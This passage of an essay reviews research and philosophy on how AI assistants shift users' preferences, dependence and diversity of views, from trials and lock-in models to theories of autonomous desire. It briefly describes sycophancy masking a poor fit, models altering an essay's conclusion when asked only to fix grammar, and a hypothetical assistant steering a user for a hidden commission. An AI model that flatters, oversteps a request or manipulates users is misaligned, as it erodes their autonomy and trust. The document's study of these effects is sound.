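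Growing attachment can be healthy too, as friends often become less exciting to each other and more important. Kirk and colleagues accept this, but they found little sign that people were getting what a friendship provides. People felt less understood as the month went on, and the decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions did no more for people's emotional or social health than the distant ones. People who had discussed their feelings every day ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics. The conversations seem to have made people want connection without doing much to meet their need for it.

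The trial also measured a change in what people wanted from AI in general. After four weeks, people who used relationship-seeking versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future than people who used distant versions, after the researchers adjusted for their initial answers. In a companion study, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The trial is good evidence for the third step of the loop because random assignment shows that the kind of AI people used changed what they said they wanted next, though they may not act on it.

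A developer would learn different things from such users depending on what it measures. If it compared ratings from the first day, it would choose a fairly warm model, but Kirk and colleagues warn that such short-term preferences overstate how much people will enjoy the model later. Ratings from the fourth week would show some of the decline. A count of returning users might show none of it, because people can come back out of attachment as well as enjoyment.

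### A reasonable wish to defer

Perhaps this dependence is nothing to warn against. People let accountants do their taxes and ask friends to word difficult messages, and few of them regret it. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, and that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Users in the conversations they flagged typically asked for the verdicts and the scripts, which suggests that many wanted to hand over the decision before Claude had said anything. They may have been right to do so. A shy person who gets help asking someone to dinner has acted on her values more fully than if she had stayed silent. Losing some skills doesn't by itself show that the dependence is harmful, since alignment doesn't require people to keep all of them.

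If the wish to defer is reasonable, people should be choosy about what they hand over and to whom. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found signs that they are. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors answered each one. For a person who put caring for others above achievement, the advisors would reply as follows:

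- One told her to go to the party because being there shows she cares.
- One told her to go because it would strengthen her reputation.
- One told her to stay home because caring for a friend also means not exhausting herself.

When asked whom they would consult about a similar decision, people chose the third kind of advisor 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. They seemed to like an advisor that shared their values but came to a different conclusion. This is in tension with the finding that people prefer flattery, but both can be true, since it may be easier to welcome disagreement about a hypothetical party than about one's own past behavior. Park and colleagues also inferred from the questionnaire which option each person's values favored, rather than asking what the person would have done, so some people who chose the "disagreeing" advisor may have agreed with it.

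People were also more reluctant to use the AI when its role was larger. They rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about drafting a message, and 38% about acting on their behalf. The fairest comparison is between consulting and acting, because those choices concerned the same six tasks. But none of the choices had real consequences, and nobody had used these advisors for more than a few minutes. Ruth might have turned down an agent that wrote to her brother unprompted if someone had offered it to her on the first day, but she encountered it only after a year of accepting drafts.

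People with less pronounced values were less likely to refuse help. In an exploratory analysis of a small sample, Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how strongly they ranked one value over another. The third with the weakest rankings turned down help with drafting 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the third with the strongest. The pattern was similar for consulting but not clear for acting. If the finding holds up, the people most willing to let an AI speak for them may also have the fewest firm values against which to check what it writes.

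## What happens when a whole population is in the loop?

When a developer retrains an assistant on users' ratings, Ruth's thumbs-up counts alongside those of millions of strangers, and the retrained assistant then advises all of them. People she has never met can therefore shift her standards. Experiments on a whole population are hard to run, so much of the work on this question uses mathematical models. One model predicts that everybody will converge on the same mistake, while another predicts that each person will stay too close to who she used to be.

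### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies lock-in, a state in which beliefs or values become fixed and hard to revise. In its model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each takes a new noisy but on average correct measurement and combines it with what they hear from others. The people hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from all the people.

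Every belief comes with a level of confidence. Let c be a person's confidence, C the AI's, and e the confidence that someone's own measurements would justify. Let h be the trust each person places in the AI, and g the trust the AI places in each person. Trust of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. At each step,

c(new) = e + hC

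C(new) = e + (N − 1)gc

Put one equation into the other, and a person's earlier confidence comes back to her two steps later, multiplied by (N − 1)gh.

Adding up confidence like this is correct if the sources are independent, but here they are not. Suppose the assistant learns from Ruth's ratings that busy people don't read long letters. It then tells her and everyone else the same thing. She takes this as confirmation, although part of what she hears is her own opinion repeated.

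If (N − 1)gh is less than 1, these echoes fade, new measurements accumulate, and everyone reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the echoes grow exponentially while the evidence from new measurements grows only linearly. Errors in the first few measurements then outweigh all later ones, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. The theorem as printed is about people's private estimates, which reach the truth in both cases, but its proof is about these combined beliefs.

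With 100 people and one AI, trust of 0.1 on both sides is the borderline between echoes fading and growing, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If trust is 0.09, each round trip multiplies an echo by 0.81, leaving 1.5% of it after 20 round trips. If trust is 0.12, the multiplier is 1.44, and after 20 round trips the echo is about 1,470 times as large.

This result depends on how trust changes as the population grows, so lock-in may not be as inevitable as it looks for an assistant with a billion users. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI simply averages its users, then g is 1/(N − 1), and the threshold becomes h > 1 for a population of any size. Lock-in would then require people to give the AI's confidence more than its face value, which is much more demanding.

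Lock-in also depends on nobody noticing the double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to discount reports that derive from earlier AI output. In a simulated feedback loop, this training reduced errors from double counting by 65% to 77% in one family of models and 79% to 91% in another. People would still have to discount what they hear from the AI.

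Another remedy is to give people different advice. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulates groups of 60 people who judge online information with an AI's help. When everyone saw the same prediction from an AI that was right 85% of the time, the group was right 85% of the time, compared with 99% when each person saw an independent prediction of the same quality. Copies of one model would not provide that independence, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

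### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. It played 100 people, whose opinions were taken from an online debating forum, and an expert they consulted. The expert had no knowledge of its own and based its view on the group's opinions. On all four topics, which included whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale.

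This result is less surprising given the instructions. The expert was told to choose one of the existing opinions, and the simulated people were told to take a clear position and not to call the issue complex. No new evidence arrived during the simulation. The result shows that such a loop can remove disagreement, but not how quickly real people would converge or whether they would go to extremes.

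The researchers looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over about a year. They sorted the concepts in these conversations into a tree, from broad subjects to narrower ones, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

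The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included every subject, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for an AI.

They then tested whether the trend in diversity turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model, as it might if the new version had learned from people the old one had influenced. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after all three switches they could study. But when they followed heavy users individually, only two of six analyses found a statistically significant decline, and neither used the main measure.

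The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People might use a new version more for certain tasks because it is better at them, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. The measure also tracks topics, not opinions, so two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate would look alike, and someone could change sides without affecting it.

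### An assistant that holds people to their past

The model from Tomašev and colleagues gives each person her own assistant. As before, V is Ruth's values, M the assistant's picture of them, λ the assistant's learning speed and α the strength of its pull. The full model adds E, the values that would serve people best in current conditions, and w, the rate at which people learn from experience to move toward E. The rates of change are

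dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Suppose Ruth's brother is slowly becoming frail, so it would be best for her to care a little more each month about spending time on family. She notices and adjusts. But her assistant learned her preferences from her past choices, so it keeps suggesting what used to suit her, which slows her adjustment.

If E moves at a steady speed v, Ruth and her assistant eventually move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The second equation then becomes v = λ(V − M), which gives the gap between them. Putting that gap into the first equation gives Ruth's lag:

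Gap between Ruth and the assistant: V − M = v/λ

Ruth's lag: E − V = v(α + λ)/(λw)

Assistant's lag: E − M = v(α + λ + w)/(λw)

The table uses the default settings from the paper's simulations (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002) and varies only the strength of the assistant's pull.

| Pull, α | Ruth's lag | Assistant's lag | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
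| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Ruth's lag triples between the second row and the third because the pull is stronger, but the gap between her and her assistant stays the same. A developer who checks only how well the assistant's picture of its user matches the user would see no difference between the two rows.

### Trust traps

Ruth can't see the difference either. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it fits their present values, so that the probability of use is

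P = exp(−γ(V − M)²)

where γ is how sensitive people are to a poor fit. At the default γ of 5, a gap of 0.02 gives a probability of 99.8% in every row of the table. The researchers call this a trust trap: close agreement keeps people using an assistant even when both have fallen behind the world around them.

Sycophancy can also hide a poor fit. The researchers represent it with an index s, which ranges from 0 (no sycophancy) to nearly 1, and replace γ with γ(1 − s). Suppose the assistant learns ten times more slowly, so λ is 0.01 and the gap grows to 0.2. Without sycophancy, the probability of use falls to 82%. With s at 0.9, it is 98%, so the user hardly reacts to an assistant that is badly out of date.

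The researchers also simulated a sudden change in conditions. People whose assistants had a weak pull adapted quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull stayed far from the new best values and kept using their assistants. "Trap" is a strong word for this, because the researchers also prove that the system is stable, so people do catch up if conditions stop changing. With the numbers in the table, the remaining distance eventually halves about every 32 steps when α is 0.1 and every 89 steps when it is 0.5. Lock-in is therefore a long delay in this model, whereas it is permanent in Qiu and colleagues' model.

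A delay can still spread to institutions such as schools and courts, because they partly follow the values people already hold. If people change slowly, institutions may too, which leaves people with less to adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions move toward people's values at a rate of 0.05 and the other settings stay the same, conditions change at half their natural speed when the assistant has no pull (α = 0), a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5.

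### Who decides which values are best?

These results depend on E, the "optimal" set of values. The idea makes sense for some practical norms. For example, people who move to a city with crowded trains do better if they learn to queue. But there may be no best answer to whether a letter should take its writer some effort, and if there is one, nobody can work it out from the writer's circumstances. Without E, the model still shows that an assistant can slow change, but not that slower change is harmful.

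Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to older values might protect people when conditions reward harmful ones, for example when a society stops protecting human rights. Their model still counts that attachment as a failure to adapt.

They also assume that α is the same for every person and value and stays constant over time. Persuasion experiments suggest otherwise, since AI's effect on opinions varied with the wording of a warning and partly faded within a month. The model's α also doesn't depend on how much someone uses the assistant, so a person who stopped using it would still be influenced as much as before. In reality, quitting would probably be the easiest way to escape that influence.

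Tomašev and colleagues relax one of these assumptions in their proposed remedy, adaptive alignment. The assistant reduces its pull on a person when her values are far from E and restores it once she has caught up. In a simulation of a sudden change, this let people leave their old values faster than a constant pull did. On its own, though, it left the assistant's picture of people out of date, so the assistant pulled them back as its influence returned. Having the assistant also learn faster during the change solved that problem.

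To do this, an assistant would have to know how far a person is from the best values. The researchers say a real system would need a substitute measure. Whoever chose that measure would be deciding which way people ought to change, and an assistant that reduced its influence only when people moved in that direction would be steering them.

Faster learning is the less controversial part, because the assistant only needs to know what Ruth values now. As λ increases, her lag falls toward 0.04, the same as if the assistant had no pull. Tomašev and colleagues caution that very fast updates might make an assistant's picture of its user swing back and forth.

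### Learning quickly from one person or from everyone

Fast learning can be harmful in an AI that a whole population shares. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one piece of evidence about a factual question. Each person then repeatedly averages her belief with those of the people she listens to and with the AI's answer. That answer is a running average of everyone's beliefs. People belong to a majority or a minority and listen mostly to their own group, so the majority's evidence gets too much weight even without AI.

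An AI that updates quickly copies this imbalance and feeds it back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too fast, there is practically no way of weighting the two groups in training that improves on having no AI across the full range of segregation and reliance they consider. If it updates slowly enough, such weightings exist.

This is compatible with the case for a personal assistant that learns quickly, because the assistant's memory can keep up with Ruth even if its developer retrains the shared model slowly. The two results conflict only if the same update is used both to keep up with Ruth and to retrain the shared model. Acemoglu and colleagues also judge success by accuracy on a factual question, so their theorem doesn't cover how quickly an AI should follow a change in people's values.

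They find that if smaller AIs each learn about a topic only from the group with first-hand knowledge of it, people learn more about every topic than they would without AI, however fast the AIs update. Replacing these AIs with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

### What would make people more alike?

Qiu and colleagues' model predicts that people will become more alike and more confident. A purely personal assistant of the kind Tomašev and colleagues describe would not have this effect, because it would keep Ruth's preferences close to her own past ones and her neighbor's close to his. People converge in Qiu and colleagues' model only if they have something in common.

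Social pressure could make people's values more alike, even without AI. So could a set of principles that a developer writes for all its assistants, like the constitution Anthropic has published for Claude. Imagine two groups who never meet and whose best values are +1 and −1. Suppose the developer's principles sit at 0 and pull each assistant's picture of its user's values as strongly as the user does. With α and λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as their best values. Whether that is a loss depends on the values. For example, few people would mind if both groups became more honest.

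*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists conditions that would affect how much AI advice makes people's decisions more alike. These include how few companies provide the models, how similar the models' answers are, how much the models adapt to each user, and how often people act on the advice.

### Evidence that AI makes people's work more similar

Most experiments on this subject study writing and ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that ideas people developed with AI were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.40 to 1.33). The effect is large, but it comes from only six results.

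In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as more people use the same AI. People wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for strange events, such as stars vanishing one by one. Three sample explanations from people were an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud, and aliens, while three from the AI all involved dark matter or something like it.

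To calculate the diversity of a population in which a share x uses the AI, imagine picking two people at random. Both may have worked alone, both may have used the AI, or one may have done each. If D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the average differences between their work in these three cases, the overall diversity is

D = (1 − x)²D₁ + x²D₂ + 2x(1 − x)D₃

With made-up values of 1, 0.4 and 0.9, diversity falls from 1 to 0.8 when half the population uses the AI, and to 0.4 when everyone does. The second half of the adopters reduces diversity by twice as much as the first, so a study of early users could badly underestimate the eventual loss.

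In the experiment, diversity generally fell as more people used the AI, and it fell most steeply if they were assumed to copy its answers. When people and the AI both contributed, diversity fell less, but it was still lower than when people worked alone. Letting people go back and forth with the AI over ideas, and drawing its answers from a more varied mix of models and personas, also reduced the loss. The average quality of the work rose, so each person has a reason to use the AI even though the group loses variety. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) suggests that such incentives may spread homogenization even where people know its drawbacks.

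AI can also change the position a text takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and allowed a random 55 to use AI. About half of those 55 had it write much of their text, and this group's essays were 69% more likely to be neutral than those of people without AI. Their essays also resembled one another more closely. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as everyone else. People who used AI only for information or advice wrote much like those who had none. But participants with AI chose how to use it, so those with weaker opinions may have left more of the writing to it.

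The researchers' other test avoids that problem. They took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by models from three companies. The students made small changes that went in different directions, while the models made larger changes that all moved the essays the same way. The models sometimes altered an essay's conclusion even when asked to correct only the grammar.

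### Evidence against a general convergence

If millions of people now write with AI, public writing might show the same narrowing, but some apparent signs of it have turned out to be measurement errors. Researchers often measure how similar texts are by using a program to convert each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that with some embedding programs, longer texts score as more similar regardless of their content.

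Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, relative to liberals' comments. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of that difference remained, so most of it had come from changes in how much people wrote. On two technical question-and-answer sites, an apparent convergence after ChatGPT's release came entirely from longer answers. Once the researchers corrected for length, the convergence disappeared on both Reddit and the technical sites. Qiu and colleagues compared concepts instead of whole texts, so this error doesn't directly undermine their WildChat result.

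The same check supports the best-known experiment on the subject. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that short stories by people who had received ideas from AI were more alike than stories by people who had not. Liu and Shu remeasured the 293 stories with three different programs and found the effect with all of them.

However, the effect may depend on how people get their ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a modified version of that experiment in which the ideas came from AI personas with varied characters. Among 97 writers, those given AI ideas did not write significantly more similar stories than those without. The sample was small, but the estimates make an effect as large as the original unlikely. Shiiku and colleagues also found that networks of AIs revising stories lost diversity, while networks that included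 people kept a better balance of creativity and diversity, according to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026).

All these studies measure what people produce, and people can write alike while still believing and valuing different things. But a developer that trains on their writing can't easily tell whether their beliefs and values have also become more alike. If people with strong opinions let an AI turn their essays into neutral ones, a model trained on those essays will represent people as more neutral than they are. The range of views it represents could therefore narrow even if nobody's views had changed.

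## Is a preference worth less because an AI helped to form it?

Even if researchers proved that Ruth's assistant had changed what she wants from her letters, she would still be happy to send her brother short, ready-made messages, and someone would still have to decide whether the assistant should keep providing them. Experiments can measure how much people change, but they can't show whether a new preference deserves less respect than the old one. Economists and philosophers were arguing about this long before AI assistants existed.

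### Something shapes every preference

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote in 1958 that a person's wants "cannot be urgent if they must be contrived for him" (quoted in Lipton, *The Mythology of Affluence*). Galbraith thought this especially true when the same process both creates and satisfies a want. He had consumer goods in mind, but Ruth's assistant also does both, since it gave her the idea that short letters are better and it supplies them.

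In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1961) replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. He argued that our only innate wants are probably for food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, and schools try to create a taste for literature. If learned wants counted for little, literature would be almost worthless.

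This supports the simplest policy for an assistant, which is to serve what Ruth wants now. Her old preference had causes too. Perhaps she valued long letters because a teacher once praised hers. Anyone who called her new preference suspect would be judging it by preferences that also had causes.

Hayek was right that outside influence alone doesn't discredit a preference, but it doesn't follow that every kind of influence is equally acceptable. He conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each one competes with many others and people also copy their neighbors. An assistant that summarizes Ruth's news, reads her brother's letters for her and answers most of her questions weakens that protection, because fewer rival influences reach her directly. But the conversations in the persuasion experiments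 only shifted people's opinions and came nowhere near determining them. How far Hayek's reply applies to AI therefore depends partly on how much of what people hear comes through one system, and how reliably its developer can choose its effect on them.

### Wanting only what is within reach

Many philosophers distrust preferences that come from resignation. In a well-known fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used it in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by giving up on what they can't have. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought people do this unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of a desire they can't satisfy. His definition depends only on this process, not on any view of what is good for the person.

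Elster worried that a government could keep the fox away from the grapes and point out, correctly, that he doesn't want any. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a similar objection to judging a society by how satisfied its people are. Someone who has lived with poverty or oppression all her life may have learned to want very little, so her satisfaction can hide how much she lacks.

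Ruth's new preference could be a case of sour grapes. Writing unaided has become hard for her, and she now says it never mattered whether the words were her own. To test this, someone could help her practice until writing felt easy again and then ask what she wants. If she wanted to write her own letters again, she had probably stopped caring about it because it had become hard. But people tend to like what they are good at, so the practice might create a new preference instead of uncovering an old one.

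Adapting to circumstances can also be wise. A violinist with arthritis who sets out to love conducting hasn't deceived herself, because she knows what she is doing and why. Some people who seem to have adaptive preferences may not have changed their preferences. They may be putting up with a bad situation that they would leave at once if offered a better one.

### Endorsing a desire now, or how it began

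The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test that does not depend on where a desire came from. As *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains it, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it and wants it to lead her to act. She must also be satisfied with this higher-order desire, meaning she has no aversion to it at a still higher level. Someone who keeps opening a chatbot at two in the morning and wishes the urge would go away fails this test. Ruth passes it because she wants to send the assistant's drafts, is glad to be a person who does, and has no deeper objection.

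But the assistant may have produced Ruth's higher-order desires too. It could persuade her to like short letters and also persuade her that sensible people like them. If two people have exactly the same attitudes today, Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both, even if one developed those attitudes over years of thought and the other absorbed them from a hidden campaign of persuasion.

The philosopher John Christman started from higher-order theories such as Frankfurt's and added the history of the desire, as Quante (2012) recounts in *Autonomous by default*. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. In simpler terms, they are:

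- She did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Ruth paid no attention while her preference changed, so the result depends on how she would have reacted if she had. If she saw a recording of the whole year, with the tired evenings, the drafts she barely read, and the suggestion that busy people don't read long letters, she might shrug or be appalled. Researchers have already shown writers replays of single sessions with an AI, so a modest version of this test is possible. But Christman's conditions concern Ruth as she was during the change, and we can only ask her now, when she already likes short letters.

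Mele also points out that Christman's rationality condition, as written, applies only to reflection on how the desire developed, so a person could meet it without being rational about the desire today. Christman told Mele privately that he wanted to require rationality in the present too.

The historical test can also count against changes that most people would welcome. Suppose a man whose family taught him to despise foreigners comes to respect them after years of working beside them. He might have fought to keep his contempt if he had noticed it fading, but few people would conclude that his respect is not really his own.

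### Which self should decide?

If Ruth's earlier and later selves disagree, an assistant can't satisfy both. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that how much weight a past desire should have depends on how the person lost it. If she changed her mind about what is worth wanting, she can rationally ignore the old desire, because it rested on a judgment she now rejects. Parfit made an exception for changes that the person regards as a corruption. Other desires fade without any change of judgment, as his own wish to be a poet did, and he found it harder to say what weight those should have.

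Parfit discussed the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If the young man thinks those later values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. But if he expects to grow wiser, he has in effect already changed his mind, because he now believes the later view is better justified.

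Parfit also considered the objection that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are the right ones. He took this seriously, but pointed out that if Ruth should give equal weight to her past, present and future values because any of them might be right, she should also give equal weight to the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right.

Parfit's view makes sense as advice to Ruth, who must always decide from her present point of view. It is less useful to her assistant's developer, because its answer changes over time. Before the change, Ruth has good reason to resist it, but a year later she can rationally ignore what she wanted when she still wrote long letters. An assistant that always follows Ruth's present preferences will therefore support any change it has already caused.

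*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) retells a case of Parfit's in which a wife is in a position like the assistant's. Her husband, a young Russian nobleman and socialist, arranges to give the peasants the land he will inherit. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he makes her promise never to cancel the arrangement, even if he asks her to. He later does ask, and Parfit thinks she should refuse. Ruth could similarly tell her assistant never to write to her brother for her. But an assistant that always obeyed that instruction would overrule her even if she later changed her mind for good reasons.

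The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Paul and Sunstein pointed out that such experiences create a problem for a popular test of government "nudges", which asks whether people think afterward that the nudge made them better off. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) imagines a man who prefers to remain childless until the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but only because it changed the values he judges it by. A thumbs-up from Ruth has the same weakness, because the AI she is rating helped to form the preferences she rates it by.

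Requiring approval both before and after a preference changes doesn't solve the problem, because a person can approve at both times and still be worse off. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a man wants to adopt and would still prefer parenthood to childlessness afterward, but becoming a parent would make him value his life far less than before.

### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and to choose on behalf of the group. Each self gives an outcome a number for how much it values it, and the outcome's total is the weighted average

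V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u is the value each self gives the outcome, and the weights w add up to 1. A person should normally give some weight to every self except one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, and may give less to a future self she hardly recognizes as herself.

The man who prefers to remain childless values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 128. With a weight of 3/4 on his present self and 1/4 on his future self, parenthood gets 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, against 12 for childlessness. Pettigrew accepts that a nudge toward adoption could then be legitimate, provided that the man's weighted values also favored it afterward. The man who would value his life less starts by valuing parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120, but would value parenthood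 at only 12 once he adopted. With the same weights, parenthood gets 99 and childlessness 120, so by this method he should not adopt.

We can now apply the method to an AI that can influence which future self will exist. Suppose Ruth values writing her own letters at 6, and will still value it at 6 if she keeps writing them. She values handing the task to the AI at 2, but will value that more once she has done it. The weights are again 3/4 and 1/4.

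| Value the later Ruth gives to handing over | Total for handing over | Total for writing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 26 | 8 | 6 |

The letters are equally good in every row. If the assistant can make the later Ruth enthusiastic enough, handing over becomes the better choice even though the letters her brother receives are no better.

Pettigrew calls a similar problem the Stoic Objection. If all selves count equally, people should often learn to love the world as it is instead of improving it, even if it is oppressive. He replies that we can reasonably give less weight to selves whose values are further from our present ones. If the most enthusiastic later Ruth got a weight of 1/10 instead of 1/4, handing over would total 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 26 = 4.4, and writing would again score higher.

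That protects Ruth from a sudden change but not from a gradual one. Suppose she hands over her letters in four small steps. Each step seems one point worse than staying put before she takes it, and five points better afterwards. Her values change little in a single step, so her later self keeps a weight of 1/4. At first, staying put is worth 6 and the next step is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 11 = 6.5, so she takes it. Every later step also wins by half a point. She ends up valuing the arrangement at 26, although the original Ruth would have valued it at 2 and refused to move to it in one step. She could stop this by looking ahead or by giving weight to her past selves, but she would first have to notice where the steps were leading.

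The method also needs weights, and Pettigrew acknowledges that many people have never set any. He thinks it is wrong for a government to steer such a person toward ends she would not have chosen for herself. He accepts that nobody forms their ends entirely on their own, but he objects to an actor with great power over people's lives shaping what they want. The same objection could apply to a company whose assistant advises hundreds of millions of people.

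### Judging the process of change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways. AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

Legitimacy in this sense depends on how a change happens, not on whether the new value is good. Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and instills a love of it through drugs and psychological pressure. A third watches jazz videos because a recommendation system keeps suggesting them. Ammann considers the first change largely legitimate, the cult's largely illegitimate, and the recommender's somewhere in between. The main difference is how far the person directed the change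 and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

Unlike a test of present endorsement, this account explains why the same love of jazz can be troubling in one person but not in another. However, some good changes can't be stopped halfway, such as the shift in values that can come with having a child. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes rule out a change that people would have welcomed, but thinks that abandoning it risks much worse. Children are also a difficult case because they have little control over their upbringing, and Ammann leaves parenting and education for further work.

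The harder problem for people who rely on AI is that the freedom to stop helps only those who can still see a reason to stop. Ruth could have closed the assistant on any evening of the year, but that freedom could help her only if she saw a reason to use it.

### A standard for the assistant's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that preferences that change can't serve as the alignment target for a general-purpose assistant. If someone's preferences change because she has learned something, the assistant can aim for what she would want if she were better informed. But neither her old nor her new preferences are better informed when the change comes from drift or adaptation, so the assistant needs another guide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the standards that suit its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal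 of a good assistant.

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' description, a good assistant admits that it is uncertain what a person values. It helps her make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It puts her values ahead of her immediate requests when the two conflict, and lets those values change through exploration, reflection, choice or drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also refuses to help her harm other people. The researchers think developers are already partway to building such an assistant, because RLHF raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it.

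This standard is attractive because it doesn't automatically change when Ruth does. A piano teacher who lets a pupil stop practicing is teaching badly even if the pupil is delighted. Similarly, someone could criticize Ruth's assistant for letting her lose her skill, and wouldn't have to prove that her present preference is false or that her old one was better.

But a rule against manipulation needs an account of which influences are manipulative, and that brings back the disputes over history and legitimacy. The standard might also be wrong for Ruth, who may simply want a ghostwriter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive list of standards and want everyone affected to negotiate them. That would prevent a company from imposing its own idea of good assistance, but the negotiators would include people who had relied on assistants for years, and those assistants may have helped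 to form their idea of good assistance.

### Learning to love opera and ceasing to have opinions

Suppose Omar asks an AI to help him understand opera. It explains the plots and suggests recordings, and a year later he loves opera and goes to performances without consulting the AI. Nina asks an AI what to think of every film, news story and colleague. She now has no opinion until she has read its answer, and she is content with this. The table shows what each view implies about their new preferences.

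| View | Omar | Nina | What could change the verdict on Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences count, whatever their origin | Respect | Respect | She says she wants to stop |
| Adaptive preferences are suspect | Respect | Suspect if she gave up because judging alone became hard | She still defers when judging alone is easy |
| Present endorsement | Respect | Respect | She wishes she relied on the AI less |
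| History of the desire | Respect | Doubtful if reliance inhibited her reflection | She watched the change happen and, thinking clearly, accepted it |
| Weighted selves | Respect if his later enthusiasm counts enough | Respect if her later contentment counts enough | She gives her later self more or less weight |
| Legitimate process | Legitimate | Doubtful | She chose the change and could have reversed it |
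| Role of a good assistant | Good assistance | Probably poor assistance | People agree that an assistant may form opinions for those who ask |

People who hold any of these views can accept Omar's new taste, but they would disagree about it if the AI had steered him toward opera because its developer secretly earned a commission on tickets. If he learned of this and still loved opera, his love would pass Frankfurt's test. On Christman's view, it would matter whether he would have resisted the steering if he had known about it at the time. A good assistant would not have hidden the commission, so the developer would have done wrong even if Omar's love of opera deserves full respect.

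Nina's case is harder for the theories that rely on her own reflection. These theories can allow deference. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin accepted that an autonomous person could choose to live under someone else's command, and a monk who takes a vow of obedience may have thought about it for years. But if someone asks Nina whether she is happy to depend on the AI, she may ask the AI that too, and her endorsement would then be another opinion she had taken from it.

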